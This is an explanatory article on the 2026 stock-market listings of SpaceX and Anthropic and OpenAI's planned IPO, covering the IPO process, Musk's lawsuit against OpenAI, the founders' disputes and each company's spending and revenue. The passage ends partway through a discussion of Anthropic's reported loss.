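# The 2026 AI IPO Race between SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic

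## The three companies and how a stock market listing works

SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 2026 all three prepared an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest IPO in history, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI was still private as of 6 December 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

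Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and runs it as chief executive. The company launches rockets, works closely with NASA and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. It entered this contest in February 2026, when it merged with xAI, Musk's AI laboratory and the maker of the Grok chatbot, as ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) reports. xAI had already merged with X, formerly Twitter, so a buyer of SpaceX shares gets a stake in a rocket maker, an internet provider, a social network and an AI laboratory. ION Analytics' *The AI IPO derby is off to the races* calls SpaceX "not a clean comp", using bankers' term for a directly comparable company.

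OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its chief executive is Sam Altman. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes Claude, a model that customers use for coding and other work. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, whose sister Daniela is a co-founder. Musk left OpenAI on bad terms in 2018, as did Dario Amodei in 2020. When the three companies were preparing to list in June, private investors had most recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, while SpaceX was aiming for about $1.8 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

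### The steps of an IPO

An American IPO usually begins when the company confidentially sends a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The prospectus, often called the S-1 after the form used to file it, describes the company's finances, its risks and the planned share sale. SEC staff comment privately on the draft, and the company revises it. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, not whether the shares are worth buying.

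When a company files confidentially, the public learns at most that a draft exists. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft on 1 June without giving a number of shares or a price, and described the filing as an option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) pointed out that the company's account of its investment risks remained confidential. A week later, OpenAI published *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a notice of a few sentences. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote, adding that it had not decided on timing. A confidential filing doesn't commit a company to going public, so it is weak evidence of when, or whether, the company will list.

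Next the company files the prospectus publicly, so anyone can read it, including competitors. Carvão (2026), in *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street*, saw this as the big change of the year, because private investors had priced the AI boom until then and public markets would now do it from published numbers. Anthropic's prospectus ran to 335 pages, according to Ortutay and Condon (2026) in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported a detail from SpaceX's prospectus: Anthropic, a direct competitor, had a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A prospectus is also a sales document, and pictures of rockets, satellites and planets dominated 14 of the first 16 pages of SpaceX's.

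The first public version usually omits how many shares the company will sell and at what price. SpaceX left both out in May, as did Anthropic (2026) in October. Each supplied its terms about two weeks later.

Those terms mark the start of the roadshow, when a company and its banks present the offer to investors and collect orders. For a draft to be reviewed in confidence, the SEC has required the company to make its prospectus public at least 15 days before the roadshow starts. Anthropic allowed exactly 15 days, and on 10 November Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It also expected to grant its banks an over-allotment option, the right to sell extra shares after the IPO, usually up to 15% more.

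Nobody may sell the shares, or accept an offer to buy them, until the SEC declares the filing effective. The orders that banks collect on the roadshow are therefore expressions of interest, and investors can still back out. These orders are also the most useful information in the process, but only the company and its banks see all of them, so everyone else relies on leaks. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that orders for SpaceX had reached twice the number of shares for sale, which is low for a technology IPO but still represents an enormous sum of money. The broker Fidelity also opened the sale to small investors, accepting customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts.

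Once the orders are in, the company and its banks set the offer price, normally on the evening before trading starts, and the banks decide how many shares each investor gets. Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 on 18 November, the same day the SEC declared its filing effective. The gap between the earlier range and the final price gives outsiders their first solid sign of how the roadshow went. A price above the range, like Anthropic's, means demand was higher than the banks had planned for.

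The offer price also fixes how much the company receives. If the shares rise the next morning, the gain goes to the investors who bought at the offer price, not to the company. Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026) reports that SpaceX's offer price was $135 and its shares first traded at $150. That gain of $15 a share went to the investors who had been allotted stock by the banks. The company also receives no money from shares that existing owners sell in the IPO. Those shares made up about 2% of Anthropic's sale.

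Once trading begins, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares. Investors then trade the shares among themselves, and the company's market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, changes with the price. At the offer price, Anthropic's market value was $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

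A figure like that is easy to overinterpret, because it values every share at a price set by trading in a small fraction of them. The float, meaning the shares the public can trade rather than those insiders hold, starts out small. Anthropic's price of $83 and value of $1.5 trillion imply about 18 billion shares. The company and existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion of them in the IPO, or roughly 6%. The same calculation for SpaceX gives about 5%.

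The sale closes within a few days, when buyers pay and the company hands over the shares. The final total is known then if the banks have already used their over-allotment option. Both sets of banks had used theirs in full by closing.

A lock-up agreement stops insiders, including founders, employees and early backers, from selling their shares for a set time after an IPO, traditionally about six months. This keeps them from flooding a new market with stock. When the lock-up ends, the float can grow quickly, and outside investors see how many of the people who know the company best choose to sell. By then the company is also publishing quarterly results, which continue the disclosure that began with the prospectus.

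### The dates

| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | 1 April 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Announced 8 June 2026 |
| Public prospectus | 20 May | 26 October | None by 6 December |
| Terms announced for the roadshow | 3 June | 10 November | – |
| Offer price | 11 June | 18 November | – |
| First trade | 12 June | 19 November | Expected in 2027 |
| Sale closed | 15 June | 20 November | – |

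OpenAI announced on Monday 8 June that it had "recently submitted" the draft. Bloomberg reported that the company filed it that day, but OpenAI's wording means it could have filed some days earlier.

SpaceX took 72 days to get from its confidential filing to its first trade, and Anthropic took 171. Almost all of the difference came from the confidential stage, which lasted 49 days for SpaceX and 147 for Anthropic. Once their prospectuses were public, SpaceX began trading in 23 days and Anthropic in 24, which left little time to read several hundred pages about a company worth more than a trillion dollars. At that pace, OpenAI could be trading less than a month after the public first sees its accounts. Its draft had been confidential for about six months by early December, and *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the listing is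 now expected in the first half of 2027.

### What it would mean to win

The press called the listings a race well before any of the three companies had gone public, though outlets differed on what the race was about. The best-known version appeared in the Financial Times' *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs set to test limits of AI boom* in May 2026, the week of SpaceX's public filing. It described a fundraising contest over which company could "command the deepest pool of capital", intensified by old quarrels at OpenAI. The executives running the sales were worried about how much the three deals could raise in total without overstretching the market.

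Much of the optimism in that article came from people with money at stake. Rob Hilmer of Goanna Capital, who expected the IPOs to be "extremely well received", had invested in all three companies, and so had an unnamed investor who pointed to almost $8 trillion in money market funds. Fundraising so far suggests they were right at least that the money was available. The Financial Times expected share sales by all three companies to push the year's US IPO fundraising well past the record of $156 billion, set in 2021. SpaceX and Anthropic alone passed that record, raising about $179 billion.

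*Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?*, by Joel Mathis in The Week, went much further, suggesting that investors' cash "could determine who ends up the winner of the artificial intelligence era". The article is a round-up of commentary from other outlets and gives no argument for this claim. Some of the commentary even counts against it. CNBC, for example, warned that cheap models from Chinese laboratories like DeepSeek, and from Western challengers including Nvidia and Mistral, could undercut the premise on which investors value OpenAI and Anthropic. If a competitor can get most of the capability for a fraction of the price, raising the most capital gives a company less of an advantage.

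Success in AI depends partly on cash, because compute is expensive and a company that cannot pay for it falls behind. Michael Field, chief equity analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the companies were "burning through cash to win the AI race" and that selling shares to the public was the cheapest way to raise more.

So "winning" can mean at least three things: listing first, raising the most money, or being able to pay for more AI development than the rivals. A different company could easily win on each measure.

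The race is simplest to judge by who lists first, which is what many headlines meant. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "potentially leapfrogging" its older rival, and by October, Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that Anthropic appeared likely to reach the public markets before OpenAI. SpaceX beat them both by five months. The value of listing first is much less clear. Semafor raised the concern in June that companies that list early may take up the money that later ones need. OpenAI's argument for waiting is that some things are "likely easier as a private company". Waiting also gives OpenAI an advantage under the disclosure rules, because it can now study the finances of SpaceX and Anthropic in detail without having to reveal its own.

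Anthropic raised more than SpaceX in its IPO, with or without the over-allotment options. On the day each company set its price, SpaceX had raised $75 billion and Anthropic $81.3 billion. The over-allotment options brought the totals to $85.7 billion for SpaceX, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *SpaceX'in halka arz büyüklüğü ek satış opsiyonuyla 85,7 milyar dolara ulaştı* (2026), and $93.5 billion for Anthropic. SpaceX comes out ahead only if its final total is compared with Anthropic's pricing-day figure. Outside the IPO, but at the same time and share price, Anthropic raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

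Private fundraising further complicates the comparison. OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors earlier in 2026, more than SpaceX raised in its IPO and more than Anthropic raised from its IPO and the private sale combined. But Anthropic also raised $65 billion in a private round in May, and including that round brings the sum to more than $180 billion, ahead of OpenAI.

If The Week is right, the ability to outspend the others on AI matters most, and IPO totals are a poor guide to it. SpaceX has to pay for rockets and satellites as well as AI compute, and Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists all three among the uses of its IPO money. OpenAI has told investors that it expects to burn through about $600 billion before it turns profitable in 2030, and a sale the size of Anthropic's would cover less than a sixth of that. Anthropic has a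 compute contract with SpaceX worth about $15 billion a year, so any IPO money it spends under that contract pays for its own AI development but is also revenue for Musk's company.

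## The quarrels that began at OpenAI

Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei were all once at OpenAI, where they argued about how to catch up with Google. Musk and Altman co-chaired the laboratory when it opened as a nonprofit in December 2015, and the other founders included Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In its founding certificate, OpenAI promised technology that would benefit the public, and open-source releases "when applicable". Amodei joined from Google in mid-2016, and both he and Musk had left by the end of 2020.

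Musk's departure is better documented than Amodei's. Musk's lawsuit made public private emails, text messages and pages of Brockman's journal, so outsiders can check much of the story of his departure against what people wrote at the time, although OpenAI chose many of the extracts. Amodei's departure never went to court, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews given years later.

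### Musk's departure in 2018

OpenAI was short of money from the start. It announced in 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2025) told the court that it received only about $133 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. About $38 million of that came from Musk. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that surpasses human ability, might require up to $10 billion of hardware, about 75 times what donors gave in those five years.

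That summer the founders, Musk included, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) published the correspondence and summarised it as showing that Musk had demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the job of chief executive. The emails support most of this, but "absolute" overstates the control he asked for. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". He expected a board of about 16 people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company to serve as the new OpenAI. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

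Five days later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could leave him with sole control of AGI, and that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". In the same email they told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about the chief executive title. Musk answered that they should either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. His reply is some of the strongest written evidence for the lawsuit he brought seven years later.

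Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and in January 2018 he told them OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board in February. Legum (2026) reports in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that he cited a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was also developing AI. OpenAI says he left because he couldn't get control and didn't believe an independent OpenAI could raise enough money. Both can be true, since he told staff as he left that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

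Brockman's journal is more awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", that converting to a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end". Musk's lawyers quoted some of these lines in a court filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quoted the longer entries containing them and argued that Brockman had been worried about falsely promising to stay a nonprofit, a promise he and Sutskever then declined to make. This explanation fits one line well, in which Brockman wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit because it would be a lie if they converted three months later, but it fits the others less well.

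OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary without Musk in 2019. But Altman sent him the draft announcement first, and by OpenAI's account Musk's only comment was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in the subsidiary. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and he declined. Whatever he was told in 2017, it is hard to believe that the for-profit itself surprised him.

### The Amodeis leave and found Anthropic

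In simple terms, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei gave two reasons, asking why anyone would argue "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). A longer Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima and based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, describes the distrust at length.

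The quarrels began in 2017, while Musk was still at OpenAI. He asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, and Amodei considered quitting. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire him.

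Later quarrels were over credit and who controlled which work. Brockman wanted to join the work on language models that produced the GPT series, but Dario, the research director, and his sister Daniela, who co-led the project, kept him out. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to complain to the board. They denied it, and Daniela called in the executive Altman had named as his source, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it.

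Altman and Brockman had complaints of their own. Brockman wrote in a peer review that Daniela abused her power by inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way, and Altman called the review "tough but fair". In November 2019, Altman told the board that Dario had been promoted to vice president of research and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Brockman also came to see a 2016 argument with Dario as a difference of philosophy. Brockman had wanted AI developers to tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario had wanted to tell the government first.

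Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo dividing AI companies into "market" companies, which sell products, and "public good" companies, which do safety research and address the technology's dangers. His ideal company was 75% public good and 25% market. He, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues then left, and seven former OpenAI leaders formed Anthropic.

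The memo is good evidence that safety and purpose mattered to him. But his conditions for staying were about whom he would answer to and work with, so concern about safety doesn't fully explain his departure.

### xAI and the lawsuit

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI and a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In a Fox News interview that April, he said he wanted an AI that sought the truth above all. OpenAI says Musk began a campaign of harassment against it while he was preparing xAI's launch, in order to help his company catch up. Asked in court whether xAI had trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models, Musk called this a general practice in the industry and, when pressed, answered "Partly".

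Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August, with 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed 13 of them before trial, including racketeering and false advertising, and Musk abandoned his contract claim in October 2025. OpenAI countersued, partly over Musk's February 2025 offer to buy the company for about $97 billion. According to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising, and the judge let the countersuit proceed.

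The jury considered two main claims. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that OpenAI took donations for a charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose. The second, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Brockman profited from the breach. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI by investing $13 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" since 2019, moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit.

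OpenAI replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so no trust existed for him to enforce. It had argued before trial that, legally, he hadn't donated to OpenAI at all. His money went first to the start-up incubator Y Combinator and to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors get an immediate tax deduction but give up legal control of the money. OpenAI also said the lawsuit was an attempt to hurt a competitor.

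The three-week trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk testified that OpenAI had used his "essentially free funding" to create an $800 billion company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman answered on 12 May that he found it hard "to even wrap my head around" the idea of stealing a charity. He also said that only a for-profit could have raised enough money. When Molo reminded him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." Two weeks into the trial, Fortune (2026) judged that neither man had come across as very sympathetic, but that Altman had the most to lose.

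On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. They found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding at once.

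Both sides overstated what the verdict showed. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that nobody following the case could doubt the theft, and that the only question was "WHEN they did it!" The jury decided neither point. Because it found that Musk had sued too late, it didn't rule on whether OpenAI had breached a trust or whether Microsoft had helped. It also didn't rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

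Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities". Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought he could struggle on appeal, because when he learned of the plans is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely reopen such questions. The verdict still stood in early December.

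Musk's companies also had other cases against OpenAI. In June a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, and xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In another case, against Apple and OpenAI, Musk's side settled with Apple in September.

### What a loss would have done to OpenAI's IPO

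Companies often go public with lawsuits pending. They disclose the suits in the prospectus, and investors pay a little less for the shares. Musk's suit was harder to handle this way because of the remedies he sought. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) lists them as up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit company.

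The last of these was the most dangerous to an IPO. In October 2025 OpenAI had turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit owning 26% and Microsoft 27%. An IPO would sell shares in that corporation. If the judge had ordered OpenAI to undo the change, the company would have had to settle who owned what before it could go public.

The money would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit, leaving less for anyone who bought shares in the for-profit. The full $150 billion, part of which Microsoft might have paid, was more than OpenAI had raised from private investors earlier in the year. A roadshow is also difficult to run when a court may be about to remove the chief executive and the president.

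Art Hogan, chief market strategist at the brokerage B. Riley Wealth, told ION Analytics that the victory had removed a significant overhang, the investors' term for an unresolved threat that weighs on a stock's price. The hearing on remedies was already under way when the jury returned, so OpenAI had been close to learning the remedies it would face if it lost. Three weeks after the verdict, it announced that it had submitted its draft prospectus.

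### Altman and Amodei in public

Altman's dispute with Amodei has played out in advertising and leaked messages rather than in court. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI, without naming it, for deciding to put ads in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign "deceptive", according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*. The quarrel was commercial as well as personal, because OpenAI gives ChatGPT away to a mass audience and wants advertisers to help pay for it, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and can do without ads. Anthropic staff called the strategy the "healthy alternative".

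Amodei was harsher in messages to colleagues. He compared the legal fight between Musk and Altman to one between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. He also called a $25 million donation by Brockman to a pro-Trump political group "evil". When Altman won classified work from the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of AI, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a Slack post.

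The best-known but least informative moment in the quarrel came at an AI summit in Delhi in February. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had the technology leaders on stage join hands, but Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead. Amodei later blamed the event's poor organisation. By June, with both companies preparing to list, he said he was "completely at peace" with each going its own way, and that the market and public opinion would decide who won.

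### Did the rivalry set the timing?

The main evidence for it comes from the week in May when SpaceX published its prospectus. Leaks that week revealed that OpenAI had sped up its IPO plans and that Anthropic had made its first quarterly profit. The Financial Times saw the leaks as a signal to investors that the two laboratories could soon follow SpaceX. Such a signal would have helped both, since fund managers who expect more AI shares within months may hold back some money for them. Both laboratories announced their confidential filings soon afterwards.

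However, the newspaper didn't identify who leaked, and the jury had cleared OpenAI on Monday of the same week as SpaceX's prospectus. Having just escaped a possible break-up, OpenAI had a good reason to hurry its IPO whatever its rivals were doing.

Any three companies selling similar shares would also have reasons to compete without an old grudge. Hogan said in June that investors have only so much money, so "you just don't want to be the last one out." One banker thought the first successful AI listing would determine which financial measures investors used to judge the rest.

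Rob Hilmer of Goanna Capital, the investor in all three companies, agreed that the timing was no coincidence but attributed it to the market. He said investors had been willing to take risks for some time, and very few large technology companies had gone public in five years, so several were bound to do so together. That is a reasonable explanation for why all three chose 2026, but it doesn't explain why their news arrived within three weeks.

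Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX dates from the same month as the leaks and made Anthropic SpaceX's biggest customer. Amodei was therefore adding to the revenue that Musk was about to show investors, which would be odd if he were trying to raise money from them before Musk did. The contract is weaker evidence about whether either man was racing OpenAI, because both men's lasting quarrels were with Altman.

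Rivalry may well have hurried the companies' announcements, but it didn't hurry their listings much. Their actions after June are better evidence of its effect than anything they leaked in May. Anthropic spent three times as long in confidential review as SpaceX had, and OpenAI let both rivals list first.

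## What the companies spend and earn

Old quarrels may have affected the timing, but all three companies wanted to sell shares because they needed money. A frontier AI company has to commit to chips and data centres years ahead, while its customers pay month by month. Private investors covered the difference for most of the boom, but by 2026 the sums had grown so large that the companies wanted money from public investors as well.

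The figures for the three companies aren't equally reliable. Auditors have checked SpaceX's annual results for 2023 to 2025. Its quarterly results since then, and Anthropic's results for 2026, come from company filings. Such interim figures are normally unaudited, though investors can sue if they are false. OpenAI's figures are leaks, mostly from material it showed to its investors.

### Why private money wasn't enough

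The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions* noted in December 2025 that listing seemed out of character for all three. The evidence of reluctance is strongest for Musk. SpaceX had stayed private for 23 years, and according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* he had long resisted taking it public. He had experienced the drawbacks of running a public company at Tesla. In 2018 regulators fined him and Tesla $20 million each over his post that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and a Delaware judge later voided his pay deal.

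OpenAI and Anthropic had not needed the stock market because private investors had given them all the money they asked for. Both were also young for a public listing. The typical American company now goes public at 16 years old, and in December 2025 OpenAI was ten and Anthropic was not yet five.

But the cost of compute kept rising. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to invest perhaps $1.4 trillion in computing power over the coming years. The Financial Times reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to Google and Amazon. Most of this money doesn't appear in the companies' losses yet, because a company that agrees to rent a data centre in 2028 records the cost in 2028. The commitments still affect how much the companies have to raise now, since suppliers want to know that their customers will be able to pay.

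OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single private round in 2025, more than any IPO had ever raised. Its next round, of $122 billion, was three times as large. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May was also larger than any IPO up to then.

The Economist argued that this couldn't go on. Private funds' assets grew by about 10% a year from 2012 to 2021, then stalled at just over $20 trillion. The pension funds and other institutions that invest in these funds had also started to demand some of their money back before committing more. And because only a small number of investors took part in each round, the typical investment grew as the rounds did. The Economist wrote that concentrating so much risk among so few investors at some point becomes unacceptable to "all but the most fearless, or reckless" of them.

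Public markets are much larger than private ones, at about $130 trillion, and spread the risk over far more people. They are also "far more discerning", and The Economist saw that scrutiny as something companies must accept in return for the money. It gave the example of Uber, which was losing money when it listed in 2019. Uber's shares did not stay reliably above their IPO price until four years later, once its cash flow was positive.

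The first half of this argument looked wrong within months. When The Economist published it, the three companies had raised nearly $120 billion in total since they were founded. OpenAI then raised more than that in a single round. Evidently, more capital was available than it had seemed, or investors were at least willing to put more of it into AI.

The point about the concentration of investors proved more accurate. The Financial Times wrote that by May OpenAI was "churning through Big Tech and sovereign backers", meaning that it had already approached most of the investors who can put in tens of billions of dollars. To cover the $600 billion it expected to burn, OpenAI would need roughly five more rounds the size of its record one, and most of the investors able to fund them already own a lot of the company.

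Investors also want their money back, which is a separate reason to go public even for a company with plenty of cash. A fund that owns shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company allows it. Once the company has listed and the lock-up has ended, the fund can sell on any trading day and return the proceeds to its own investors, such as pension funds.

### SpaceX and the cost of xAI

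SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 1 June version of its prospectus, divides the company into three segments. Tunguz gives the capital spending for each, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as rockets, satellites and chips.

| 2025, $ billion | Revenue | Operating income | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
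| Space | 4.1 | –0.7 | 3.8 |
| AI (including X) | 3.2 | –6.4 | 12.7 |
| Whole company | 18.7 | –2.6 | 20.7 |

SpaceX had an operating loss of $2.6 billion, meaning the costs of running the business exceeded its revenue by that amount. Its net loss, which also includes interest, tax and investment gains or losses, was larger, at $4.9 billion, mainly because it paid $1.9 billion in interest.

Without the AI segment, SpaceX would have had an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. Starlink and the rocket business earned $7.8 billion before depreciation and share-based pay, nearly enough to cover their $8.0 billion of capital spending. With only those businesses, the company could still have listed, but it wouldn't have needed to raise $75 billion. The AI segment lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue and accounted for more than 60% of SpaceX's capital spending.

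That segment came from xAI, which SpaceX took over on 2 February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued the combined company at $1.3 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026). Two months earlier, a sale of existing shares had valued SpaceX alone at $800 billion. Because Musk controlled both companies, American accounting rules required SpaceX to restate its past results as if the two had always been one. SpaceX's 2025 results therefore include a full year of xAI and X, although it owned neither at the time. Before the prospectus, PitchBook estimated SpaceX's 2025 revenue, excluding xAI and X, at nearly $16 billion. The prospectus reports $15.5 billion for rockets and connectivity together.

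Substantially all of the AI segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X, through advertising, subscriptions and data licensing. The segment lost $4.0 billion in 2023, of which $3.8 billion was a write-down, mostly of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the site.

xAI and X brought their debts with them. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until something more permanent replaces it, and used it to pay off loans to X and xAI. Among them were xAI notes with an interest rate of 12.5%. The bridge loan costs between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points more than a benchmark rate, so xAI's lenders had been charging far more than SpaceX's did.

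The loan's terms also require SpaceX to repay it from the proceeds of an IPO within six months of receiving them. Unless SpaceX refinanced the loan first, nearly a quarter of the $85.7 billion from the IPO was going to lenders whose money had just paid off the old debts of X and xAI.

By the end of March SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt and $23.7 billion of cash and short-term securities. In the first quarter it spent $10.1 billion on capital projects, $7.7 billion of it on AI, while its operations brought in about $1.0 billion of cash. At that pace the $23.7 billion would have lasted less than eight months. SpaceX nonetheless said in its prospectus that it had enough funding for at least a year. It could borrow more, and it said it could spend less on data centres if necessary. Capital spending instead rose to $18.4 billion in the second quarter, and Fortune (2026) reports that $15.8 billion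 of that went to AI.

SpaceX's revenue also rose, to $7.8 billion in the second quarter, and revenue from its AI segment was up 247% from a year earlier. Almost all of the AI increase came from renting chips to other companies, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. The AI segment still lost $1.26 billion, and Starlink remained the only profitable segment. The shares fell by as much as 11%, which fits The Economist's description of the public market as discerning.

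SpaceX did much better in the third quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue of $14.6 billion, operating income of $2.8 billion and net income of $4.4 billion. AI revenue was $7.6 billion, nine times its first-quarter level, and overtook Starlink's revenue.

This profit may overstate how well the business performed. Net income was $1.6 billion higher than operating income, so a good part of it came from outside the company's operations. Some of the growth came from acquiring Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, under an option that priced Cursor at $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

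Depreciation is the main reason SpaceX can report a profit while spending more than its revenue. When SpaceX buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. In 2025 it recorded $6.7 billion of depreciation and similar charges, against $20.7 billion of capital spending. When a company keeps doubling its purchases, its reported costs lag well behind its cash spending. In the third quarter SpaceX reported a profit even though it spent $19.6 billion on capital projects, more than its revenue.

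SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect $35 billion to $40 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). That would bring the total for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion. The proceeds of the company's June IPO, the largest in history at the time, would cover about one year of spending at that level.

SpaceX's executives say each AI investment pays for itself within a year. After the third quarter, that claim looks more plausible than it did in August. AI revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, and the company had spent about $36 billion on AI capital projects from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. But revenue isn't profit, and most of that revenue came from one customer. Analysts don't expect SpaceX to fund itself soon. Gerut cites forecasts of $197 billion of capital spending in 2028 and $350 billion of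 debt in 2029.

### Anthropic's profit and its $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic grew faster than either rival. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites the company's prospectus, which reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and the company made its first operating profit, $974 million. Because it had lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, it had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

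For the same six months, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. Nearly all of the loss came from how the company had borrowed.

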